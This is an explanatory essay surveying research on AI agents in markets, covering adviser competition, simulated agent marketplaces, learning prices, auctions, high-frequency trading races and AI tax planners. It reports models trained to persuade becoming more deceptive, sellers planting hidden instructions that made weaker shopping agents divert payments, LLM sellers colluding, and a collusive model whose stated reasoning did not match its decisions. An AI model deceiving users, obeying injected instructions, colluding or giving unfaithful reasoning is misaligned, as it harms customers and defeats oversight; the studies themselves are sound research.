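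Collina and colleagues also consider developers who all aim for a perfectly aligned model and miss in random directions. The errors average out with enough models, but their formula requires many. With ten possible actions and ten states, 415 models would guarantee an ε of at most 0.1 with 95% probability, where payoffs run from 0 to 1. Fewer may be enough when the weights are well chosen. But the calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful for models trained on much the same text.

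Language models may also fail to specialise when it would be profitable. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites coordination games by Ballestero, Hosseini, Khanna and Shorrer in which people learned to choose differently from one another when that earned them more, while language models kept making similar choices. The first part of the A-and-B example depends on one provider switching from A to B. If language models set the providers' strategies, all three might stay with A even when 400 users wanted B.

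A better model can also make providers more alike. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies platforms that choose which developer's model to offer. In one example, users fall into two groups of equal size. The first model scores 0.90 with one group and 0.35 with the other, and the second scores 0.85 and 0.80. Two platforms offer different models, each group uses the one it prefers, and the average score across users is 0.85. Then a third model arrives with an average score of 0.84, higher than either existing model's average. Both platforms switch to it, and the average score across users drops to 0.84. In the paper's image-generation experiments, new models increased variety only if they were sufficiently different from the existing ones.

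Some researchers think the danger of similarity is overstated. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) simulates employers who use algorithms to rank job candidates. Employers picked better candidates when they shared one algorithm that combined many separate assessments than when they used separate algorithms, though they did worst when they shared an ordinary algorithm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market. Combining assessments helps in hiring because each one adds information about the candidate. It would not help the 300 users in the three-provider example, because no provider is willing to give them the less common answer.

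### Users who differ or misjudge

The guarantee for biased advisers covers a single user, or many who want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users with different goals, provided that advisers can treat each user differently. If they have to treat everyone alike, competition may leave all users uninformed. Suppose two advisers know a fact that two users need. The first adviser gains 0.25 if user 1 learns it and 0.75 if user 2 does not, and the second has the same preferences with the users swapped. If each adviser must tell both users or neither, both stay silent, because each then earns 0.75 rather than 0.25.

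With personal advice, each adviser can inform only the user it wants to. Informing that user raises the adviser's payoff whatever the other adviser does, so both users learn the fact and each adviser's payoff falls to 0.25. The advisers are in a prisoner's dilemma that benefits their users.

Better decisions by users don't always raise total welfare. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) shows that a single biased adviser can produce more total welfare than competing advisers if its payoff reflects real benefits to society. For example, an adviser that exaggerates how well a vaccine protects the person who gets it might persuade more people to get vaccinated, which would also protect others.

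Users may not recognise good advice. *Moloch's Bargain* reports simulations in which language models trained to win over an audience became less honest. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. If real users respond the same way, an adviser can win them with persuasive falsehoods, and a rival that switches to honest advice may not attract anyone.

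## Marketplaces where customers and firms both adapt

Customers who are easily persuaded could send an AI agent to shop for them. Shahidi and colleagues argue that this would help most in markets where firms profit from customers' mistakes. One of their examples is phone contracts, where many people pick the wrong plan for the amount of data they use. Suppose one plan costs $20 a month plus $10 for each gigabyte over the allowance, and another costs $35 with unlimited data. A customer who expects to stay within the allowance but usually exceeds it by 3 gigabytes usually pays $50 on the first plan. An agent that had read the customer's old bills would choose the second, and the firm would lose the extra $15 a month it had earned from the mistake.

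Agents search more widely than people do. They can start negotiating a holiday rental a year and a half ahead and keep many negotiations going at once. They should also be harder to sway with uninformative advertising. If they consistently chose better products, firms would have more reason to spend money on quality and less reason to spend it on persuasion. This would raise both the total gain and the customers' share of it.

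Price differences between shops persisted despite similar predictions from many economists that the internet would eliminate them. Shahidi and colleagues explain that firms found ways to make their prices hard to compare. Easier search can even raise prices when products differ, because customers who find exactly what they like will pay more for it. Firms will probably adapt to shopping agents too.

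### Searching, asking and paying

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe a market simulated at Microsoft in which LLM agents act for both sides. In the main experiments, 100 customers each have an assistant agent and 300 businesses each have a service agent. The businesses are Mexican restaurants in one version and building contractors in another. An order takes four steps:

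1. The assistant searches and receives a list of businesses with short descriptions.
2. It messages the ones it chooses, for example to ask about parking.
3. Their service agents answer and send offers with items and prices.
4. The assistant pays for the offer it accepts.

Each customer wants one to three items and one or two features, such as parking or live music. An order is worth twice the average price of its items to the customer, or nothing if any item or feature is missing. A customer who needs parking and orders food that costs $20 on average gains $22 at a suitable restaurant that charges $18. The same customer loses $15 at a restaurant that charges $15 but has no parking.

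The researchers compared the consumer welfare the agents achieved with the welfare from simple rules for choosing a business. With an ordinary keyword search, the proprietary models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did better than choosing the cheapest business with the right items, but no better than choosing at random among businesses with both the right items and the right features. When a perfect search gave each assistant the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the maximum welfare. These two models were evidently good at asking questions and choosing between suitable businesses, and lost most of their potential gains when searching for those businesses.

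Smaller models varied widely in performance. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b outperformed the company's proprietary GPT-4o in the restaurant market with both kinds of search. Qwen3-14b did badly throughout, sometimes stopping before it had paid and sometimes buying far too much.

### The first offer usually wins

Longer lists of search results made customers worse off. When the number of results in the restaurant market rose from 3 to 100, consumer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all the businesses, but this did not improve its outcomes.

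One likely reason is that assistants tended to accept the first offer. They did so 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely accepted the third. An assistant that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get its first offer from one of them. Accepting the first offer does no harm when all the offers are equally good, which may be why some models did so well with a perfect search.

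This habit rewards businesses for answering quickly. Suppose three restaurants earn $6 per order and compete for 100 customers. The customers' agents take the first offer 60% of the time, the second 27% and the third 13%, roughly as GPT-4.1 did with contractors. If the restaurants are equally fast, each earns $200. If one pays $60 for faster replies, it earns $300 after that cost, and the other two earn $120 each. Each restaurant earns more by paying, whatever the others do, but if all three pay, each is left with $140 and the customers get the same food as before. Bansal and colleagues warn of such an arms race, in which a restaurant gains more from speed than from better food or lower prices.

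A marketplace could probably prevent this race by collecting offers for a minute and delivering them together in random order. The experiments did not test this design, but the leading models showed almost no preference for any position in a list of search results, so they might compare offers fairly if they saw them all at once.

### Sellers that mislead

The researchers also had some businesses put misleading text in their descriptions, including invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors and instructions meant to override the assistant's own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted it too, though the strongest hidden instructions sometimes worked on Gemini. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and the small Qwen3-4b, hidden instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business, and ordinary persuasion also had some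 effect.

Agents can therefore protect customers from misleading marketing, but a weak agent may be easier to cheat than a person, who would not obey an instruction hidden in a restaurant's description. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to trick, but sellers would also have time to look for new tricks. In the simulation, neither side learned from earlier orders, so sellers had little reason to look for new tricks, and a business that cheated a customer did not lose that customer's next order.

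### A bar that learns its prices

*AI-Farol* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) studies a much simpler market in which both sides learn. It builds on the El Farol bar problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur introduced in 1994. Every week, people decide separately whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't too crowded. The bar does nothing in the original problem, but in this version it can offer discounts on its full price of 10. Customers who go gain their enjoyment minus the price, and those who stay at home gain nothing.

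The researchers paired four kinds of customer with four kinds of bar, with ten customers in each simulation. The first kind of customer follows a simple rule based on average recent attendance, and the second uses the people it has seen at the bar to estimate who else will come. The other two are no-regret learners and Q-learners. One bar never changes its price, two set prices using forecasts of demand, and the fourth uses Q-learning to find profitable prices. All sixteen pairings ran for 10, 100 and 1,000 rounds, ten times each.

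The table gives results per round for the longest runs. The first number is the bar's profit, and the second is the customers' combined gain, calculated as total welfare minus that profit.

| | Fixed price | Simple forecast | Flexible forecast | Q-learning bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-rule customers | 54.6, −20.5 | 28.1, 6.0 | 54.1, −19.8 | 37.0, −3.4 |
| Belief-updating customers | 22.5, −9.4 | 8.7, 32.8 | 18.6, 8.3 | 8.1, 32.0 |
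| No-regret customers | −0.1, −0.2 | 9.6, 0.7 | 0.5, −0.2 | 49.0, −6.8 |
| Q-learning customers | 3.0, −2.7 | 9.8, 31.6 | 4.6, −2.0 | 10.2, 17.8 |

The bar with a fixed price did best against simple-rule customers. Between five and six of them came whatever it charged, so a discount only reduced revenue. These customers would have been better off staying at home.

At the same fixed price, the bar lost nearly all its customers when they could learn. Average attendance by no-regret customers was 4.7 in runs of 10 rounds, 0.95 in runs of 100 and 0.10 in runs of 1,000, by which point the bar was making a small loss. A ten-round trial would therefore have missed most of the decline. Attendance by Q-learning customers fell to 0.42. A business could do well for years without adjusting its prices, then lose its customers once they had agents that learned what a visit was worth.

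Forecasting demand was not enough to win the learners back. The bar with the more flexible forecast attracted almost none of them, and the bar with the simpler forecast succeeded mainly with Q-learners. The Q-learning bar attracted, on average, 8.6 of the ten no-regret customers.

That last pairing had the highest total welfare, 42.1. The bar made more profit with a fixed price and simple-rule customers, but total welfare was then only 34.1. Since the price only divides the gains, total welfare depends on how many people come to the bar and how crowded it is.

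But in the pairing with the highest total welfare, the customers' combined gain fell from 28.0 per round in the 10-round runs to 10.8 in the 100-round runs and −6.8 in the longest, while the bar's profit rose from 15.9 to 49.0. This resembles the seller that gives its goods away until a no-regret buyer is used to buying and then raises the price, although the researchers did not test whether the bar steered its customers this way. A no-regret guarantee also covers only the rules a learner can choose from, here a small set of attendance rules. Results varied between runs, so the size of the customers' loss is uncertain.

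Customers had no other bar to go to, and a competitor would probably have limited what the Q-learning bar could take from them. The number of customers also matters, because with only ten, one person's decision can noticeably change how crowded the bar is.

### Price cuts, crowding and disappointment

When both sides learn, each may keep reacting to what the other did last. Suppose a bar is pleasant with up to six customers, and only three come at a price of 10. The owner cuts the price to 5 and nine people come, which raises revenue from 30 to 45. But the customers find it too crowded, and the next week only four return, so revenue drops to 20. The owner doesn't know why it dropped and cuts the price again, and the crowd comes back.

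Polenakis and colleagues expect this cycle to die out if both sides adapt slowly and to continue if they adapt quickly. They did not test this by varying the speed of learning or looking for cycles within individual runs. The runs pairing no-regret customers with the Q-learning bar give some indirect evidence that the cycle can continue. If play were settling down, longer runs should give more similar results, but as runs got longer, the variation in attendance between them grew from about 7% of the average to 18%. In theory, some learning agents can also cycle forever.

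Prices can change repeatedly even when only the firm is reacting. Against simple-rule customers, the simple-forecast bar charged very different prices in different runs, although attendance hardly changed. The bar apparently mistook random variation in attendance for a response to its prices. A regulator who saw only the prices might wrongly blame the customers for the instability.

### When everyone knows everyone's limit

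The bar misread its customers because it knew too little about them, but more information can also make a market work worse. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) found this by changing what LLM agents knew while keeping the trading rules the same. In one test, a double auction, three buyers and three sellers each submit one sealed price for one unit of a good. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Otherwise they don't trade, and they can't submit new prices.

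In one condition, agents knew their own value or cost and how the buyers and sellers ranked. In another, they also saw everyone's exact values and costs. The table shows how much of the maximum possible surplus they achieved when all six agents ran on the same model:

| | Rankings only | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
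| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Of the ten models tested, only Gemini 3.7 Flash did better with full disclosure. The auction still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, and these pairs could have produced more than 99% of the possible surplus, but many pairs failed to trade because the seller asked for more than the buyer had bid.

The earlier trade worth 40, where the seller's cost is 60 and the buyer's value is 100, shows why. If neither side knows the other's limit, asking 95 is risky for the seller, because the buyer might value the item at only 80. The seller might therefore ask 75. The buyer faces the same risk and might bid 85, so they trade at 80 and each gains 20.

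Uncertainty about each other's limits had kept both sides' demands modest. With full disclosure, the seller knows that the buyer can pay up to 100, so it asks 90, expecting the buyer to prefer a gain of 10 to nothing. The buyer knows that the seller can go as low as 60, so it bids 70 for the same reason. The bid is below the ask, so they don't trade, and both get nothing. Any price from 60 to 100 would be a Nash equilibrium if both named it, but with one sealed price each, they have no way to agree on one.

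As this explanation suggests, full disclosure did the most harm where buyer and seller had the most to divide. In markets where the least valuable worthwhile trade created a surplus of 35–50, nine models completed fewer trades under full disclosure. Where that trade created only 2–8, several models completed more, probably because knowing the exact limits helped them find the narrow range of prices that suited both sides.

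Different models also did worse with full disclosure when they traded with one another. In all six combinations of four models, they achieved 4.9–14.6 percentage points less of the possible surplus. But the researchers set every model to low reasoning effort. A real auction may also be repeated many times, and agents that kept missing profitable trades might learn to ask for less.

### How much the rules decide

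Claude Opus 5.5 achieved about 30 percentage points less of the surplus with full disclosure than with rankings only. With rankings only, replacing it with any of the other four models in the table would have changed the result by less than 5 points. So the disclosure rule mattered far more than the choice of model, as long as the rule was a good one. With full disclosure, the choice of model mattered a great deal, and newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.1, released in 2025, achieved much more of the surplus than Opus 5.5.

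The best rule also depends on how hard it is to find a good trade. Erdogan and colleagues had pairs of agents trade goods that the two agents valued differently. With two kinds of goods, GPT-6 Sol achieved 97.7% of the possible gain when it knew only which goods the other side preferred, and 90.8% when it knew the exact values. Ten kinds allowed many more possible exchanges, and knowing the exact values improved the results of nine of the ten models. GPT-5.1, for instance, rose from 63.8% to 80.4%.

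Another option is to give the exact values to a mediator instead of the traders. The researchers tested four models with a mediator that proposed an exchange, which both traders had to accept. When given the exact values and told to maximise the total gain, the mediator came close to the maximum. In the same two-good markets, agents negotiating directly did better without the exact values. A marketplace could therefore use detailed information to find good trades without showing either trader the worst deal the other would accept, but only if both trusted it with that information.

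In other studies, the agents themselves made more of a difference. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* compared nine models in 9,840 supply-chain negotiations and concluded that a model's capability determines how much value it creates. The agents had to choose a quantity as well as a payment, so a better agent could increase the total value. In *AI-Farol*, total welfare ranged from just below zero to 42.1 under the same basic rules, depending on how the bar and its customers learned.

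The people who write market rules may not have planned for agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that dealings between agents could plausibly come to outnumber those involving people, while existing institutions assume that human-speed oversight is enough.

### Whose agent it is

The case for agents as consumer protection depends on the agents working for the customer. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that customers bring with them from those a platform lends them. A platform's agent is convenient and may have better data about the platform's products, but it can steer customers towards whatever earns the platform most. An agent that customers bring can compare platforms, so a platform has a reason to slow it down or block it. If a platform runs the search, lends out the agents and decides what sellers learn about buyers, it can take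 back much of what agents would otherwise save their users.

Even a loyal agent has to decide how much to reveal. A firm that knows exactly what a customer wants can offer a more suitable product, but it can also charge close to the most that customer would pay. In an earlier draft of their chapter, Shahidi and colleagues wrote that regulation would probably be necessary to protect consumers from such pricing, and they expect some agents to withhold information. The double auctions suggest that withholding it would be wise. When only the sellers knew everyone's exact limits, the sellers' share of the gains rose for all four models tested.

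## The speed race on stock exchanges

Bansal and colleagues warned that restaurants might pay to answer customers' agents faster than their rivals. Automated trading firms have competed on speed for years, and theirs is probably the best-measured arms race of this kind. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) recount in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* that these firms have paid for microwave links between markets, undersea cables and space on exchange rooftops. The firms once measured their speed in thousandths of a second, and now use millionths or even billionths.

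### Racing for an outdated price

Most stock exchanges trade continuously. Anyone can post an offer to buy or sell shares at a stated price, and the offer stands until someone accepts it or its owner cancels it. The exchange's computer processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Firms called market makers post many of the offers. They post prices for both buying and selling and earn the difference, called the spread.

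Suppose a market maker offers to buy 1,000 shares of a fund that tracks the US stock market at $99.99 each, and to sell 1,000 at $100.01.

1. The price of a futures contract on the same stocks jumps in Chicago. Every firm's software can calculate that a share of the fund is now worth $100.06.
2. The offer to sell at $100.01 is now out of date, or stale, so the market maker sends a message to cancel it.
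3. Firms A and B each send an order to buy all 1,000 shares at $100.01.
4. A's order arrives a few millionths of a second before the other two messages. A buys the shares for 5 cents less than they are worth and gains $50. B and the market maker are too late.

This is latency arbitrage, which means profiting from public information by reacting to it first. The market maker loses the $50 and has to charge a wider spread to make up for such losses, so ordinary investors pay for them.

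If A and B are equally fast, each wins half of these races and averages $25 per race. Either could win them all by spending $10 per race on faster equipment, but if both do, each averages only $15. This is another prisoner's dilemma, like the one in the trade worth 40. The race does correct the fund's price a few millionths of a second sooner, but that is unlikely to benefit an investor.

### Faster firms, same prize

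Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied a real version of this trade, between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and a fund that tracks the same index. The median arbitrage opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. But the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded, less than a hundredth of one percent of the index. They estimated this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

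Faster trading didn't reduce the profit because the profit depends on how far the price has jumped. Firm A gains $50 whether it reacts in 97 milliseconds or 7. Under continuous trading, whoever arrives first gets the shares at the posted price, so A and B can compete only on speed. If they competed on price, they would bid against each other for the underpriced shares until little profit was left.

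### Counting the losers

Ordinary market data would show that A bought 1,000 shares, but not that B and the market maker had tried to act at the same moment. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill therefore used a complete record of the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including notices of failed attempts. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had used its legal powers to obtain the record, which covers the shares of 350 large companies on 43 trading days in 2015 and contains about 2.2 billion messages.

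The researchers counted an event as a race when at least two participants tried to accept or cancel offers at the same price, and at least one succeeded and one failed. Their messages also had to arrive so close together, typically within about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second), that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first.

On average, each share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, only one or two pairs a day would have come within 200 microseconds of each other. The first successful message most often beat the first failed one by 5 to 10 microseconds, though the average margin was 79 microseconds. A share's races together took about 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for 22% of the trading volume. The average race was worth about £2.

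Six firms accounted for more than 80% of both wins and losses in the races. The most successful one won 21% of the races and was the first loser in another 18%. So no firm had pulled far ahead of the other leaders, but firms without the fastest equipment rarely won. Nine weeks of data are too few to tell whether the leading firms' advantage grew over the years. Firms outside the top six bore most of the trading losses. By value, they had posted 58% of the offers accepted in races but accepted only about 20% themselves.

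### The cost to investors

To estimate what each race was worth, Aquilina and colleagues compared the price in the race with the market price ten seconds later. About 29% of races lost money by this measure, so some of the signals that firms race on are unreliable. Total race profits were 0.42 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value of all trades. Spread over only the trades outside races, the cost was 0.53 basis points, or about 53 pence on a £10,000 share purchase and £53,400 for a fund that trades £1 billion.

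These amounts look small next to the sums traded, but investors pay little to trade in the first place. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that eliminating latency arbitrage would reduce the cost of liquidity, meaning what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17%. All these estimates depend on how close together two messages must be to count as a race:

| | Within 50 microseconds | Main estimate | Within 3 milliseconds |
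|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trading volume in races | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Race profits, in basis points of all trading | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Possible reduction in the cost of liquidity | 7% | 17% | 42% |
| Worldwide race profits in 2018 | $2.3 billion | $4.8 billion | $8.4 billion |

The worldwide figures use London's rate for other stock markets, which may work differently, and leave out futures, bonds and currencies. They are therefore only a rough indication of scale.

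The figures also cover only what firms win, and the message data don't show what they spend on winning. If firms kept upgrading until their costs used up their winnings, nearly all of the $4.8 billion would be waste. If new firms find it hard to enter the race, the leaders keep some of it as profit, which is a transfer from investors. Six firms dominate the race in London, which makes some lasting profit plausible.

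### Why trading still became cheaper

The London data contradict Bill Harts, a lobbyist for high-frequency traders, who called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth". But the industry has good evidence that automation has helped investors. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) found that introducing automatic price updates on the New York Stock Exchange increased algorithmic trading and narrowed spreads, especially for large companies. Aquilina and colleagues agree that the move from human to electronic trading lowered costs. Most of the fall seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s.

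These findings are compatible because they compare today's markets with different alternatives. Suppose investors paid 10 basis points per trade when people handled the orders. In the London data they paid about 3.2, and without latency arbitrage they might have paid 2.6. Automation would then have saved them 6.8 basis points, and eliminating latency arbitrage might have saved them another 0.6.

Some firms contribute to both effects. Of the offers accepted in races, two of the six leading firms in London posted more than they accepted, while the other four accepted about five times as much as they posted. A ban on fast trading would therefore remove some useful market making along with the races.

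### Replacing the race with an auction

Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, which would still allow fast computers but remove most of the reward for being slightly faster. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price.

If the fund's value jumps halfway through the interval, the market maker has 50 milliseconds to cancel its offer, which is plenty of time for a computer. Even if it fails to cancel, A and B have to compete on price. If A bids $100.03, B can bid $100.05, and so on until the price is close to $100.06. Most of the $50 then goes to the market maker. A lead of 10 microseconds matters only if the news arrives in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which happens about one time in 10,000.

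Batch auctions would not protect market makers from traders who know something the rest of the market doesn't, so spreads would not disappear. A trader who needs to buy on one exchange and sell on another at the same moment might also dislike waiting for an auction while the price on the other exchange moves. The estimated 17% saving is theoretical and assumes that prices can move in very small steps, whereas exchanges set a minimum step. Where that step is already as wide as the spread, investors might be able to buy or sell more shares at the same price instead of getting a better one.

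Exchanges have a financial reason to keep the race going. According to a16z crypto's summary of a talk by Budish, they make their money by selling data and speed rather than from trading fees. An exchange that removed the advantage of being faster would lose customers for its fastest connections.

Many of the reforms that exchanges have proposed are speed bumps, which delay orders instead of batching them. Aquilina and colleagues list five such proposals from 2015 to 2019. The US exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds and uses that time to update certain offers that automatically follow the market price, so a sniper arrives too late to trade at the old price. The delay doesn't protect ordinary offers, because the owner's cancellation has to wait as long as the sniper's order.

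In 2019, the US exchange Cboe EDGA proposed a four-millisecond delay only for orders that would accept an existing offer, which would have given market makers a head start. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, rejected the plan in 2020 because Cboe had not shown that it would treat traders fairly. Cboe's European exchange runs very short batch auctions alongside continuous trading, but Taiwan's stock exchange, which had long matched orders in batches, switched to continuous trading in 2020.

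### Traders that learn to hold back

The programs in a speed race can follow fixed rules while their owners adapt. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated speculators that use reinforcement learning to learn how much to trade. These speculators have private information about an asset's value and trade alongside noise traders, who buy and sell for unrelated reasons. The speculators learned to earn more than they would under competition, without any agreement or communication.

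A small example shows what they gain by trading cautiously. Two speculators know that a share is worth 12 cents more than its current price. Every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by 1 cent, and both pay the final price. Their profits, with the first speculator's listed first, are:

| | Second buys 3,000 | Second buys 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First buys 3,000 | $180, $180 | $150, $200 |
| First buys 4,000 | $200, $150 | $160, $160 |

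Each speculator earns more by buying 4,000 shares, whatever the other does, so competition should leave them with $160 each. If both hold back, they get $180 each. The extra $40 they make together comes from the people who sell to them. The price also rises by 6 cents instead of 8, so it reflects less of what the speculators know.

Dou and colleagues identify two mechanisms that can keep traders cautious. With price triggers, the speculators watch the price because they can't see each other's orders. If it moves more than expected, they trade aggressively for a while, which makes cheating unprofitable. This works only when noise traders have little effect on the price. In the example, buying 4,000 instead of 3,000 moves the price by just 1 cent. The other speculators couldn't detect that if noise traders often moved the price by 5 cents.

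Shared learning biases can have the same effect even when results are very noisy. If a speculator program happens to lose money on a large order, it may avoid large orders and never discover that it was unlucky. A lucky result does less lasting damage, because the program repeats the order and learns its true value. Bad luck also costs more on large orders. For example, an unfavourable move of 5 cents costs $200 on 4,000 shares but $150 on 3,000. Programs that learn in the same way can therefore all become too cautious without punishing each other. The two UCB sellers that kept prices high may have had a similar problem, since neither found out what undercutting would earn.

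Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion because the word normally implies a secret agreement. The objection seems fair when the behaviour comes from learning biases, because no trader is then responding to another's cheating. But the people on the other side of the trades lose the same amount whatever the behaviour is called.

Batch auctions would not solve this problem. The simulations build on a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle in which the market already pools all orders and trades them at one price. Pooling orders removes the reward for arriving first, but traders can still profit by ordering less.

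### Language models in financial markets

LLM agents are unlikely to compete directly in the speed race. A model that took a tenth of a second to respond would be 500 times too slow for a race decided within 200 microseconds. LLM agents could still choose what to trade and how much, so how they behave in slower markets matters more.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tested LLM agents in a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers can post offers at any time, as on a stock exchange. Sellers colluded much more when they could send each other messages. Pressure from an authority figure increased collusion, while regulatory oversight reduced it.

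LLM traders can also produce poor prices without colluding. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that prices and trades in its double auctions were further from the competitive equilibrium than in markets with human traders. A price that stays too high is therefore not enough evidence that sellers are cooperating.

Reading the agents' written reasoning may not establish whether they are colluding either. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of LLM trading agents, describes a pricing experiment in which the model whose reasoning most faithfully reflected its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level. The most collusive model stated its intention to cooperate, but its reasoning did not faithfully reflect its decisions.

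Most of this evidence comes from simulations, and the survey found few studies of agents trading with each other in live markets. Message data like London's could help, because they identify who sent each order and include failed attempts. But as far as Aquilina and colleagues knew in 2021, most regulators did not collect such data, and exchanges did not keep them consistently.

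## The regulator as a learning agent

People write the rules of stock exchanges and tax systems and often leave them unchanged for years. A regulator could instead use a program that revises the rules as it learns how traders, firms or taxpayers respond. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on income tax in a simulated economy.

### A planner that sets taxes

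In a simulated economy, four or ten workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade with each other and build houses. Each worker is a reinforcement-learning program that is rewarded for coins and penalized for the effort each action takes. A house takes one unit of each material and earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. The least skilled workers learn to gather materials and sell them, and the most skilled learn to buy materials and build.

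The planner is another reinforcement-learning program. At the start of each of ten tax years, it sets a rate for each of seven income brackets. The simulation then shares the revenue equally among the workers. The planner receives data on what workers earn and own, but not on how skilled they are.

One of its goals was to maximise equality times productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same. If two workers have 80 and 20 coins, equality is 0.4 and the product is 40. A tax that left them with 55 and 35 would lower the total to 90 but raise the product to 70.

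This measure gives much more weight to the poor. With four workers, it multiplies the poorest worker's coins by 2, the next one's by 4/3, the next one's by 2/3 and the richest one's by 0, then adds up the results. An extra coin for the richest worker therefore raises the total only if taxes redistribute some of it to the others.

### Two nested learning loops

The workers learn in an inner loop and the planner in an outer one, and each makes the other's task harder. When the planner changes a tax rate, work that used to be worthwhile may no longer be, so the workers have to learn again. Until they do, the planner gets misleading results. For example, a 90% tax on high incomes can look excellent at first because workers keep building out of habit, then terrible once they learn to stop.

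Zheng and colleagues reduced this instability by training in stages:

1. The workers learn without taxes, and the cost of effort rises gradually. Otherwise beginners, who tire themselves out without earning much, may learn to do nothing.
2. The planner sets largely random taxes, at first capped at 10%, so that the workers learn to respond to many different tax schedules.
3. The planner gradually makes its choices less random and starts to optimise, while the workers keep learning.

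The workers also updated their strategies ten times as often as the planner did.

### The gain over the Saez formula

The researchers compared the planner with a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. At each income level, the formula sets the tax rate on an additional coin at

(1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + *a* × *e*),

where *G* is the weight society gives to people who earn more than that, *a* describes the distribution of incomes, and *e* is how strongly incomes respond to taxes. In a simple economy that met the formula's assumptions, the planner learned nearly the same rates.

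In the building economy, the planner beat Saez's formula by 12% on equality times productivity with four workers and by 8.6% with ten. On a second measure, which adds up workers' wellbeing and gives more weight to the poor, it led by 8% and 2% respectively. But a simplified version of US federal tax rates often did better than Saez's formula on equality times productivity, and in one of six scenarios the planner's lead over those rates could have been due to chance.

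The formula fell short partly because it assumes that workers don't affect one another. When the tax on high incomes rose, the best builder bought less wood and stone. Prices and sales fell, so the poorest workers earned less even though the higher rate never applied to them.

The usual way of estimating *e* gave about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. If *G* is 0.4 and *a* is 1.5, for example, raising *e* from 0.87 to 3 lowers the tax rate from 31% to 12%. Zheng and colleagues used the best value in their comparison, so the planner's lead doesn't come from a poor estimate of *e*.

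### Learning to avoid tax

High earners learned to lower their taxes by moving work, and therefore income, from one year to another. Suppose the tax is 40% on the first 100 coins earned each year and 10% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in total. A worker who earns nothing in the first year and 200 coins in the second pays 50.

The planner created this kind of opportunity itself by setting, on average, its highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and much lower ones between 160 and 510. The researchers did not see workers shift income under the federal rates, which rise with income. If the two rates in the example were reversed, steady earnings would be taxed 20 and uneven earnings 50. The planner achieved the best results despite the avoidance, so a tax schedule that people can game may be better overall than one they can't.

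These workers could change only when and how they worked. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the planner's advantage depends on the welfare measure and on limiting workers to the simulation's list of actions. Real taxpayers can also hide income or move abroad. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) cites a simulation by Lazebnik and Shami in which tax evasion emerged when taxpayers guided by language models faced an enforcer that used reinforcement learning.

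Language models may also find gaps in real tax law. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) report that one model identified an apparently new way to reduce US taxes. Tax agencies could use the same ability to find loopholes before taxpayers do.

### Planners built on language models

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced both kinds of learner, the workers and the planner, with a language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model played up to 100 workers, with incomes and backgrounds based on US census data. One was a 32-year-old entrepreneur who saw higher taxes as a punishment for success. The workers and the planner learned by reading records of what they had tried and how well it had worked, so the model needed no retraining.

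The planner did much better when it changed taxes less often. It reached 90% of the best possible welfare when a tax year lasted 128 steps, but 62% when it lasted eight. Workers needed about 120 steps to adjust to a new schedule, so in the shorter years the planner was judging taxes by behaviour that was still changing.

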